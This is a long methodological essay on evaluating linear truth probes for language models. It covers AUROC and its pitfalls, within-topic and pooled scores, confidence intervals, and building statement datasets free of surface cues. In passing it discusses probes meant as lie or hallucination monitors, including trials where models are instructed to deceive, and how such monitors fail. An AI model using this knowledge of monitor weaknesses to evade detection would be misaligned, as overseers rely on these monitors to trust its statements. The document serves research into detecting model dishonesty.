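Suppose a probe trained on city statements has a cut-off of zero. On a new topic, it gives two true statements scores of 4.1 and 3.6, and two false ones 2.2 and 1.5. It classifies all four as true, so its accuracy is 0.5, but its AUROC is 1.0 because both true statements score higher than both false ones. A cut-off of 3 would raise accuracy to 1.0, but choosing it requires labeled statements from the new topic or other knowledge about that topic. Someone who knew that half the statements were true, for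 instance, could put the cut-off at the median score.

Near-chance accuracy alone can't show that a learned boundary holds no information about truth in a dataset, but Liu and colleagues drew that conclusion about the boundary learned from TruthfulQA for some of the new datasets.

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports that a direction separating answerable from unanswerable questions still separated them on new datasets, but the best cut-off varied. Choosing a cut-off on each dataset's validation data improved the results by 2.7 to 23.7 percent. But when *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* tested Azaria and Mitchell's method on TriviaQA facts written out by a language model, adjusting the cut-off brought no significant gain. The scores for true and false statements probably overlapped too much for any cut-off to work well.

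The same problem arises when the style changes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes on correct and wrong versions of medical facts. For Gemma-2-2B, a probe trained on textbook wording had an AUROC of 0.733 on that wording and 0.753 on patients' wording. But the paper concludes that a cut-off tuned on one style doesn't carry over to another, even where AUROC does.

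AUROC is therefore the better measure of whether a direction still ranks true statements above false ones. Someone who plans to use the probe on unlabeled data needs to know its accuracy at a threshold fixed beforehand.

Accuracy also depends on the share of true statements. Namjoo and colleagues found that their six-feature classifier was highly accurate on two benchmarks, SelfCheckGPT and OpenBookQA, but scored little higher than always choosing the more common label would. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on true statements and accuracy on false statements, avoids this problem.

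AUROC makes large improvements look small near its upper limit. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) therefore reports 1 − AUROC, the share of true–false pairs that the probe ranks wrongly. Raising AUROC from 0.98 to 0.99 halves this error, just as raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 does. On the paper's statements from Wikidata, the error fell from 0.18 for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 for one with 72 billion. Each doubling in model size cut the error by about 14 percent, but this steady trend appears to level off when plotted as AUROC.

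### A high AUROC from the topic alone

A high AUROC doesn't show that a probe has avoided shortcuts. In the earlier mix of 100 capital statements, 80 percent true, and 100 birthplace statements, 20 percent true, a probe that detects only the topic gives every capital statement a 1 and every birthplace statement a 0. Of the 10,000 pairs of one true and one false statement, it ranks 6,400 correctly and ties on 3,200. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.80.

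| True statement | False statement | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Birthplace | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| Capital | Capital | 1,600 | 800 |
| Birthplace | Birthplace | 1,600 | 800 |
| Birthplace | Capital | 400 | 0 |
| All | All | 10,000 | 8,000 |

The pooled AUROC, computed over all the statements together, is 0.80, although AUROC within either topic is still 0.5. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relationship as

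pooled AUROC = λ · (AUROC within groups) + (1 − λ) · (AUROC between groups)

where λ is the share of true–false pairs whose members belong to the same group. Here λ is 0.32, and the probe gets all its success from the other 68 percent of pairs, where its AUROC is 0.94. If a dataset has only one statement per group, λ is zero and the pooled score contains no within-group comparisons at all.

Bulut compared AUROC across and within problems for a probe that predicts, from the first four tokens of a solution, whether a model will solve a math problem. The data contained 256 attempts at each of 128 problems. On eight attempts per problem, pooled across problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its AUROC within problems was 0.496, with a 95 percent interval from 0.466 to 0.527. The probe had mostly learned which problems were hard.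 Scoring each attempt by the success rate of the other 255 attempts at the same problem gave a pooled AUROC of 0.981 without any information from the attempt itself.

A probe trained on pooled data may learn only what separates the problems, so its chance-level score doesn't prove that the activations contained no information about individual attempts. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average activation and trained a new probe. Its within-problem AUROC was 0.490 after four tokens and 0.556 after 32, so there was a weak signal.

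Easy comparisons can also raise a pooled score. In a geological example from *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025), distance to the nearest fault predicted the location of gold deposits with an AUROC of 0.89 across a whole survey region, but 0.66 among places within 5 km of a fault. Adding absurd statements such as "The city of Paris is in a teacup" to a test set could raise a truth probe's AUROC in the same way.

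### A low AUROC despite perfect ranking within topics

Pooling topics can also hide a probe's success within each one. Suppose two topics are the same size and half the statements in each are true. In one topic, the probe gives false statements a score of 0 and true ones a score of 1, and in the other it gives them 2 and 3. AUROC is 1.0 within each topic but 0.75 overall, because the true statements that score 1 rank below the false ones that score 2.

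More topics can widen the gap. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, analyze scores built this way for any number of groups. With K topics of equal size, the pooled AUROC is 1/2 + 1/(2K), so a probe that is perfect within each of ten topics has a pooled AUROC of only 0.55.

They recommend averaging the within-group AUROCs when a score will only rank items within a group, and pooling the groups when it has to rank items across them. A monitor that applies a single cut-off to every topic needs good separation across topics, so a high average within-topic AUROC isn't enough.

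The mix of topics can decide which of two methods looks better. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 uncertainty scores on 11,019 answers from Stable LM 2 12B across four tasks. In the half of the data reserved for confirmation, 239 pairs of methods had the same winner on every task. For 66 of those pairs, some mix of the tasks gave the losing method the higher pooled AUROC. All 66 reversals disappeared when the researchers converted each method's scores to ranks within each task, using a conversion they fitted on the other half of the data. Many reversals also depended on the marking scheme. Of 62 reversals found in the first half of the data, only 13 held up in the second half under all three schemes.

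### Comparing the two statements in a pair

Within-pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the true statement scores higher than the false one. Anything the template or a shared name adds to both scores cancels out. Suppose the true and false statements about Paris score 5.2 and 4.9, and those about Bissau score −3.1 and −3.6. Within-pair accuracy is 1.0 and pooled AUROC is 0.75, but accuracy with a cut-off of zero is 0.5, because the probe classifies both Paris statements as true and both Bissau statements as false.

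Comparing two statements cancels only what they have in common, so the countries' offsets still affect the comparison in a city pair. Any difference in length or negation between the true and false answers also keeps its full effect, which is how the six-feature classifier could choose wrongly in all 131 of Namjoo and colleagues' reversed pairs.

*LUMOS* (2026) applies the same idea to multiple-choice questions. A truth probe scores each of the four answers, and the highest-scoring one counts as the prediction. Chance accuracy is 0.25, so these results aren't directly comparable with scores on pairs.

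Within-pair accuracy can overstate how well a probe judges single statements. A monitor is usually given a claim without its opposite, while a pair comparison relies on exactly one of the two statements being true. Suppose that truth raises a statement's score by 1 and falsehood lowers it by 1, that each score also includes independent normal noise with standard deviation 1, and that both statements in a pair share an offset.

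| Standard deviation of the offsets | Within-pair accuracy | Pooled AUROC | Accuracy at the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Large offsets leave within-pair accuracy unchanged but greatly lower the other two scores. Even with no offsets, accuracy on single statements is lower than within-pair accuracy, because the two members of a pair are on average 2 apart, while a single statement is on average only 1 away from the cut-off.

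### Reading a score below 0.5

A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 ranks statements as consistently as one with an AUROC of 0.9, but it usually scores false statements above true ones. Scores with no relation to truth would give an AUROC close to 0.5.

Small deviations from 0.5 can be due to chance. If the scores are random and the test set has 50 true and 50 false statements, AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so 0.42 is unremarkable. With 500 of each, the standard deviation is about 0.02, so 0.42 is unlikely to be due to chance.

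One possible explanation is a dependence between training and test items, as with memorized names in the city pairs. The success rates in Bulut's analysis have the same defect. Each attempt is left out of the success rate used to score it, so within a problem, successful attempts always score lower than failed ones, and the AUROC is exactly 0. Reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 1.0, although the only information they contain about an attempt is its own missing label.

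The other main explanation is that the probe learned a feature whose relation to truth is reversed in the test data. This happened when Poulis and colleagues tested early-layer probes on negated statements. Reversing those probes would make them work on more negated statements but fail on affirmative ones. Similarly, reversing the probe trained on ally trials in *The Truth Was Never Gone* would correct its results on rival trials but ruin them on ally trials. Training on both kinds of trial had a different effect from reversing the probe. In four models trained with rewards, the final-layer weights of the ally-trained probe and the probe trained on both kinds had cosines between 0.53 and 0.59, whereas a probe and its reverse have a cosine of −1.

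A low score may also be specific to one fitted probe. Jayabahu's experiment varied the wording of instructions to deceive rivals. Probes refitted for each of 14 wordings had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, but a single probe fitted once on another wording never scored below 0.875. The spread among the refitted probes is therefore not good evidence that some wordings stopped the model from representing truth.

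Reversing a probe after seeing the test labels is tuning on the test set, just like using those labels to choose the layer or the cut-off. If every probe with an AUROC below 0.5 is reversed, the reported AUROC can never be below 0.5, and a useless probe tested on 50 true and 50 false statements would average about 0.55. The distortion is much larger when the probe really is inverted on a new topic. An AUROC of 0.05 becomes 0.95, although someone without labels from that topic would have had no reason to reverse the probe.

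Supervised training fixes a probe's sign, but contrast-consistent search trains without labels and leaves the sign undetermined, so researchers need to set it using labeled statements from outside the test set. They may also use some labeled statements from the new topic and test on the rest, but the result measures adaptation to that topic instead of transfer without labels.

### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

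AUROC gives equal weight to every pairing of a true statement with a false one, but a monitor uses a single cut-off, usually a strict one. For a monitor that flags false statements, the false-positive rate is the share of true statements it flags, and recall is the share of false statements it flags. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses AUROC to study how separable different kinds of lie are, but acknowledges that practical lie detectors need strict limits on false positives.

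*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tests probes that flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers. On LongFact, one of its test sets, a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.867 and caught 64.5 percent of the invented entities at a false-positive rate of 10 percent. If 100 of 1,000 entities were invented, the probe would correctly flag about 65 of them and wrongly flag 90 of the 900 genuine ones, so only about 42 percent of its flags would be right. Obeso and colleagues consider even their best probes too unreliable for practical deployment.

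The two measures can also rank methods differently. On solutions to math problems by the same model, a probe trained together with small adapters inside the model had a slightly higher AUROC than the linear probe (0.875 compared with 0.864) but lower recall at the 10 percent rate (0.648 compared with 0.688).

Another language model produced the LongFact labels by searching the web, and errors in those labels affect the figures. In a test with planted errors, this method missed 19.4 percent of them and flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged entities. Some of the probe's apparent false positives may therefore be fabricated entities, and some of its apparent misses may be real ones.

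Since scores can shift between topics, a cut-off that flags 10 percent of the true statements in one topic may flag 40 percent in another. Researchers should choose the cut-off on validation data and report the false-positive rate it produces on the test data. A very strict limit on that rate also requires a large test set, because with 100 true statements, a limit of 1 percent allows only one false positive.

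Some uses require probabilities as well as a ranking. A probe is calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the statements it gives a probability of 0.8 are true. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves it unchanged. Bao and colleagues converted the scores of one type of probe into probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to scores and labels. They fitted the curve on the training data. The curve can give wrong probabilities on a new topic if the scores shift or the share of true statements changes. If half of the statements used to fit the curve were true but only 10 percent are true in use, only about 31 percent of the statements given a probability of 0.8 will be true, even if the scores of true statements and of false ones are distributed as before.

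### Intervals that resample groups

Treating related statements as independent evidence makes a confidence interval too narrow. Suppose a test set has ten topics with 100 statements each, and a probe gets 95 right in each of five topics and 65 right in each of the other five. Its accuracy is 0.80. Treating the 1,000 statements as independent gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.78 to 0.82.

A grouped bootstrap instead draws ten topics at random, with replacement, keeps all the statements in each, and computes accuracy on the resulting set. Over thousands of repeats, the middle 95 percent of the accuracies here range from 0.71 to 0.89. This interval is wider because the main uncertainty is how many easy and hard topics the test set happened to include.

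Confidence intervals should come from resampling entities if the claim is about new names within the same topics, or from resampling topics if it is about new topics. With only three topics, no interval is reliable, so it is better to list the three scores.

Namjoo and colleagues computed intervals for the six-feature classifier by resampling whole pairs. Its AUROC was 0.715 on 790 TruthfulQA pairs, with an interval from 0.691 to 0.740. On a subset of 95 pairs, the AUROC was 0.702 and the interval was about three times as wide, from 0.625 to 0.776. Bulut's pooled score of 0.849 came from 1,024 attempts at only 128 problems, and resampling problems gave an interval from 0.735 to 0.919.

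Resampling groups can also make an interval narrower. If a probe gives the same label to both statements in every true/false pair, it gets exactly one right per pair, so accuracy is 0.5 in any sample of whole pairs. Resampling single statements would add variation that the pairing rules out.

When two methods share a test set, the interval should be for the difference between their scores. In another experiment, Bulut used features of each question to predict whether models would solve it. Adding signals from the first 512 tokens of the solution raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, but the interval for the improvement ran from −0.054 to 0.167, so the data were consistent with anything from a slight loss to a substantial gain. Such intervals also treat the fitted probe as fixed. Measuring how much the result depends on the training data requires repeating the split and the training.

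### The numbers to report

A reader needs the following to interpret a truth probe's test results:

- the number of true and false statements in each topic, and the number of distinct entities
- AUROC within each topic, the average of those values, and the pooled AUROC
- accuracy at a cut-off fixed before testing, with balanced accuracy if the labels are uneven
- within-pair accuracy, if the statements come in pairs
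- for a monitor, recall at a stated false-positive rate, the false-positive rate actually observed on the test set, and a check of calibration if anyone will use the probabilities
- the floor from a text-only classifier, on the same split and the same metric, as Garg gives for accuracy
- intervals that resample entities or topics, including one for the difference between the probe and the floor
- scores below 0.5 as they stand, with a note of which data fixed the sign, the layer and the cut-off, and whether the researcher refitted the probe for each condition

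## Building statements without the cues

A text-only floor or a stricter split can reveal a cue but doesn't remove it from the data. To remove cues, researchers can write pairs that differ in as few words as possible, delete pairs whose style reveals the label, or make the false statements more believable, but each of these methods can also introduce new cues.

### Changing only the words that decide the label

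A minimal pair is a true and a false statement that differ only in the words that determine the label. Vicidomini gives the example of "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The two statements have the same subject, template and length, so a probe cannot use any of these to identify the true one.

Vicidomini avoids pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is not a star" because, although the change is small, "not" affects the activations in its own way. Swapping a noun keeps both statements affirmative and lets the researcher study negation separately.

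Minimal pairs don't control for the swapped words. If "planet" appeared mostly in false statements across the dataset, a probe could learn to rely on that word. The true word may also be the more likely continuation, as "star" probably is after "The Sun is a".

### A million statements from Wikidata

Wu and Wei used minimal pairs on a much larger scale. Their Truth dataset has 1,151,844 statements built from Wikidata5M, a public collection of facts that each consist of a subject, a relation and an object. The construction works as follows:

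1. Choose relations in which a subject usually has only one correct object, such as place of birth. Otherwise a swapped object might also be correct.
2. Write one template for each relation. Wu and Wei began with 38 relations and dropped one because they could find false objects for only 758 of its 1,657 subjects.
3. Drop any fact whose subject and object share a word, since a statement like "The University of Oxford is located in Oxford" gives itself away.
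4. Rank the subjects by fame and sample from every tenth of the ranking, so that famous names don't dominate.
5. Write one true and one false statement about each subject, borrowing the false object from another subject in the same relation. "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps" is false.
6. Keep all statements of a relation on the same side of the split. The test set has 36,000 statements.

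The labels come from a lookup in the database, so no language model writes or judges a sentence. Each relation has equal numbers of true and false statements.

Some labels may still be wrong. The 37 relations include the languages a person speaks and the places where a person worked. These can have several correct answers, and Wikidata may not list them all. If 4 percent of the "false" statements were true, even a perfect probe would have an error (1 − AUROC) of about 0.02, because it would rank those statements alongside the other true ones.

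Wu and Wei's main probe reads every layer at every token. The errors given earlier for Qwen2.5, 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.056 at 72 billion, are this probe's results on the held-out relations after training on a million labels. Larger models also needed fewer labels. Wu and Wei describe the error after training on D labels as

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) · H / (D + H)

Here the floor is the lowest error the probe can reach on a given model with enough labels, unlike the text-only floors above. H is the number of labels needed to bring the error halfway from chance to this floor. H was about 8,200 for the smallest model, where the halfway error is about 0.34, and 240 for the largest, where it is about 0.28. A simpler probe that reads one layer at the last token needed 1,788 labels on the smallest model and 15 on the largest to get halfway to its own floors.

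The main probe needed 6,200 labels to reduce the error on the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.20, and it did not reach 0.10 even with a million. So if a probe with many weights does badly on new relations after training on a thousand statements, the cause may just be too little data.

The improvement with size may occur because larger models know more of the facts, since the sampling includes obscure subjects. Larger models may also be better at judging which object is plausible, and the minimal pairs don't control for that. The improvement therefore doesn't show that larger models represent truth more cleanly.

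### What the pairs still give away

Wu and Wei found spelling cues in two of the test relations. A text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.85 on given names and 0.61 on statements that one thing is a subclass of another. In one given-name pair, for example, the true statement is "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi", and the false one ends in "Angelo". The filter for shared words missed the match between "Genichi" and "Gen'ichi" because they are spelled differently. Wu and Wei left both relations in the test set, so separate scores for each relation would be useful.

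Borrowed objects can also make a claim absurd. One false claim is that HMCS Windflower, a Canadian warship, is operated by Kentucky State Fair. A model could reject this without knowing who operated the ship, because a fair is unlikely to operate any warship. This example may be easier than most pairs in the Truth dataset, because it comes from a related dataset for which Wu and Wei kept only the pairs that a small language model judged correctly, about one in eight.

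For comparison, Wu and Wei examined 26 public datasets used in AI safety research, on subjects such as toxic comments and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They could score 14 of these with a text-only classifier based on words and word pairs, and its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. With only 32 training labels, their main probe reached at least 0.90 on seven of the 14. These results show how common wording cues are in safety data, but they don't give an estimate for datasets of factual statements. Garg's floors for the Marks and Tegmark datasets are more relevant to factual statements, and most of those were close to chance.

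Cues can build up when a language model writes the pairs. For another of their datasets, Wu and Wei had Claude write 522,671 pairs of a harmful request and a similar harmless one. A program recounted the words every minute and listed those that appeared too often on one side, so that later pairs could use them on the other. Even so, "own" appeared only in the harmless request in 14,815 more pairs than only in the harmful one. "Never" had the opposite imbalance, of 13,896 pairs. Another round of editing reduced these imbalances to 5,988 and 7,377.

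The original imbalance in the word "own" affects 2.8 percent of pairs, so a classifier using that word alone would reach an AUROC of only about 0.51. But a classifier can combine many such words. True and false statements written by a model could come to differ in wording in the same way, so a researcher needs to recheck them once they are all written.

### Deleting the pairs that carry the cue

Rewriting a dataset requires checking every new statement. Audit-Prune, a method by Namjoo and colleagues, avoids this by keeping the original wording and deleting the pairs that contribute most to a cue. They applied it to TruthfulQA using six features of negation, hedging and length. Their text-only classifier had reached an AUROC of 0.715 with the same features.

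The method first measures how the true and false answers differ on each feature, in standard deviations. Let dᵢf be the difference in feature f within pair i (the true answer's value minus the false one's), and let βf be the classifier's weight on that feature. The score of a pair is

bᵢ = sum of |βf| · |dᵢf|, over the features where the pair follows the overall trend

For example, suppose true answers tend to be longer and have more negation words, and the weights are 0.8 for negation and 0.1 for length. If a pair's true answer is 2 standard deviations higher on negation but 1 lower on length, the pair scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Its length adds nothing to the score because it goes against the trend. A pair whose true answer is 0.5 higher on negation and 1 higher on length scores 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the first pair would go before the second.

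1. Fit the text-only classifier to the remaining pairs and score each pair.
2. Remove the pair with the highest score.
3. Refit the classifier, recompute the scores, and repeat until the cross-validated AUROC is no higher than a chosen limit.
4. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that can return without pushing the AUROC above the limit. Repeat until no more can return.

With a limit of 0.53, Audit-Prune kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that it had removed and then restored. The AUROC fell to 0.528, with a 95 percent interval from 0.503 to 0.557. Refitting matters because the importance of each feature changes as pairs are removed. When Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs only once and removed them in that order, they couldn't get the AUROC below 0.583.

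They also tried AFLite, an older method that removes pairs that a set of classifiers can predict from sentence embeddings, the vectors a language model assigns to whole sentences. With 476 pairs left, the six features still had an AUROC of 0.603. This comparison favors Audit-Prune, which selects pairs by the same six features the test uses. For the same reason, Audit-Prune's 0.528 may be slightly optimistic even for those features.

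### Tests on reversed cues

To test whether pruning changes what a classifier learns, Namjoo and colleagues reused their pairs with reversed cues and their ordinary factual pairs, 131 of each. The table shows the average accuracy of their nine classifiers trained on vectors from pretrained models and, separately, the accuracy of the six-feature classifier.

| Training pairs | Nine classifiers, reversed cues | Nine classifiers, ordinary answers | Six features, reversed cues | Six features, ordinary answers |
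|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 790 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 476 at random | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| 476 kept by Audit-Prune | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

Pruning improved eight of the nine classifiers on the reversed pairs, five of them by a statistically significant margin. Accuracy on ordinary answers hardly changed. The classifiers therefore relied less on the cues after pruning, although an average of 0.59 is still poor.

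The six-feature classifier still got every reversed pair wrong. This is compatible with an AUROC of 0.528 on the pruned data, because the false answers in the reversed pairs have two or three negation words and the true ones have none, so even a slight preference for negation can select the false answer. This suggests that the remaining cues still point in the original direction.

The last column shows that after pruning, the six-feature classifier got 68 percent of the ordinary answers right, more than any of the other nine. These answers must therefore contain surface cues of their own, so a classifier that gets 61 percent of them right is not necessarily detecting truth.

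Audit-Prune can remove only the features on its list. For example, it counts negation words without distinguishing between them, so equal counts could hide the fact that "nothing" appears only in true answers. A longer list would catch more cues, but Namjoo and colleagues warn that the method might then overfit.

Pruning also changes the mix of topics. It kept 6 of 6 pairs about misinformation and 78 of 100 in the general category of misconceptions, but only 6 of 22 about superstitions, 3 of 16 about nutrition and 1 of 10 about politics. When the correct answer to a question is naturally a denial, removing the cue can require dropping the question. Limiting deletions per topic would preserve more of the original mix, though probably with a higher AUROC or fewer pairs overall.

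The method also needs enough pairs that don't follow the trend. In HaluEval QA, where the six features reach 0.973, the method might have to delete almost every pair. Namjoo and colleagues measured the cues in that dataset but did not prune it.

### False statements that the model finds likely

Azaria and Mitchell produced most of their false statements by inserting random values, which gave sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* replaced these with false statements to which the language model assigns high probability, as measured by low perplexity.

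For each fact, the researchers put every possible value into the template and computed the model's perplexity on each sentence. They discarded the fact if the true sentence's perplexity was not in the lowest tenth, because they assumed the model didn't know it. For each remaining fact, they randomly drew one false sentence from those with a perplexity less than 1.1 times that of the true one, giving likelier sentences a somewhat higher chance. The original false statement about tantalum gave its chemical symbol as Cs, while the new one gave it as Tm, which looks more like the correct symbol, Ta.

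The table shows the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's probe at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, the layer with the highest average accuracy of the five. Each probe was trained on topics other than the one it was tested on.

| Topic | Original test statements | New test statements | New test and training statements | Number of statements, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 1,458 → 674 |
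| Inventions | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 876 → 336 |
| Chemical elements | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 930 → 118 |
| Animals | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1,008 → 116 |
| Companies | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1,200 → 326 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.77 | |

Probes trained on the original statements lost an average of 9 percentage points on the new ones. The loss was 3 points for cities and 20 for animals. The animal result is uncertain because only 116 statements remained, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Training on the new statements recovered only part of the average loss. The paper emphasizes that training on either set gave broadly similar results on the new statements, and presents this as evidence that the probes generalize.

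The drop is good evidence that implausible false statements had made the original test easier, because the researchers also removed facts that the model seemed not to know, which should have made the new test easier. That filter is imperfect, though. The researchers found that models consistently assign low perplexity to certain values whatever the subject, so a true sentence can pass just because it ends in one of those values.

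The method also creates a new likelihood cue. If the true sentence has a perplexity of 20, a false one can have any value below 22, including 10. The method sets no lower limit, and the false statements were often more likely than the true ones. A probe trained on such data could learn to label unlikely text as true. The same imbalance is useful for testing, as in the likelihood test by von Klinski and colleagues. Training data is better when the true statement is more likely in about half of the pairs and the likelihood gaps are of similar size in both directions.

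Researchers can also get believable errors by collecting the model's own. The same researchers asked each model every question in a subset of TriviaQA ten times and kept the questions it answered correctly about half the time. One set of answers from Llama 2 included "Guinevere was married to Arthur" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere". Probes trained and tested on these answers had an average accuracy of at most 0.59 for Llama 2 and 0.58 for OPT-6.7b.

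These low scores can't be attributed to plausibility alone. A question that the model gets right half the time may concern a fact it barely knows. GPT-4o mini labeled the answers by comparing them with a key, so some labels may be wrong. The answers are also no longer minimal pairs, so they can again differ in wording and length.

### How often each object appears

The popular values that passed the perplexity filter can also become a cue. If a model tends to give "grassland" as a habitat, many of its false statements about animals may end in that word. Borrowing objects from other subjects can cause the reverse problem, in which common objects appear mostly in true statements.

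Suppose a relation has ten possible objects. One is correct for 55 percent of the subjects, and each of the other nine is correct for 5 percent. The table shows how well the object's name alone predicts the label under three ways of choosing false objects.

| Choice of false object | Share of false statements with the common object | AUROC from the object alone |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong object, with equal probability | 5% | 0.75 |
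| Wrong objects in proportion to their frequency | 26% | 0.64 |
| The common object whenever it is wrong | 45% | 0.55 |

Drawing false objects in proportion to their frequency, as Marks and Tegmark did with countries, leaves a cue here. The common object is correct for 55 percent of subjects, so it can't be the false object for any of them. The cue almost disappears when there are many objects and none is very common.

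Researchers can remove the imbalance completely by shuffling the true objects among the subjects until no subject has a correct one. Each object then appears equally often in true and false statements. If one object is correct for more than half of the subjects, they have to drop some of those subjects first.

The choice of split matters more when the balance is exact, because a probe that memorizes names can then score below chance on a random split, as with the city pairs. Holding out whole relations, as Wu and Wei did, prevents most of this, but some names can still appear on both sides of the split because statements about citizenship, location and origin can mention the same countries.

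Holding out a relation also doesn't remove what the language model learned about it from its training text. A probe that has never seen statements about film languages can't have learned from their labels that Hindi is a common answer, but the model may have learned this in training. If common objects appear mostly in true statements, a probe that tracks likelihood can still score higher because of the imbalance.
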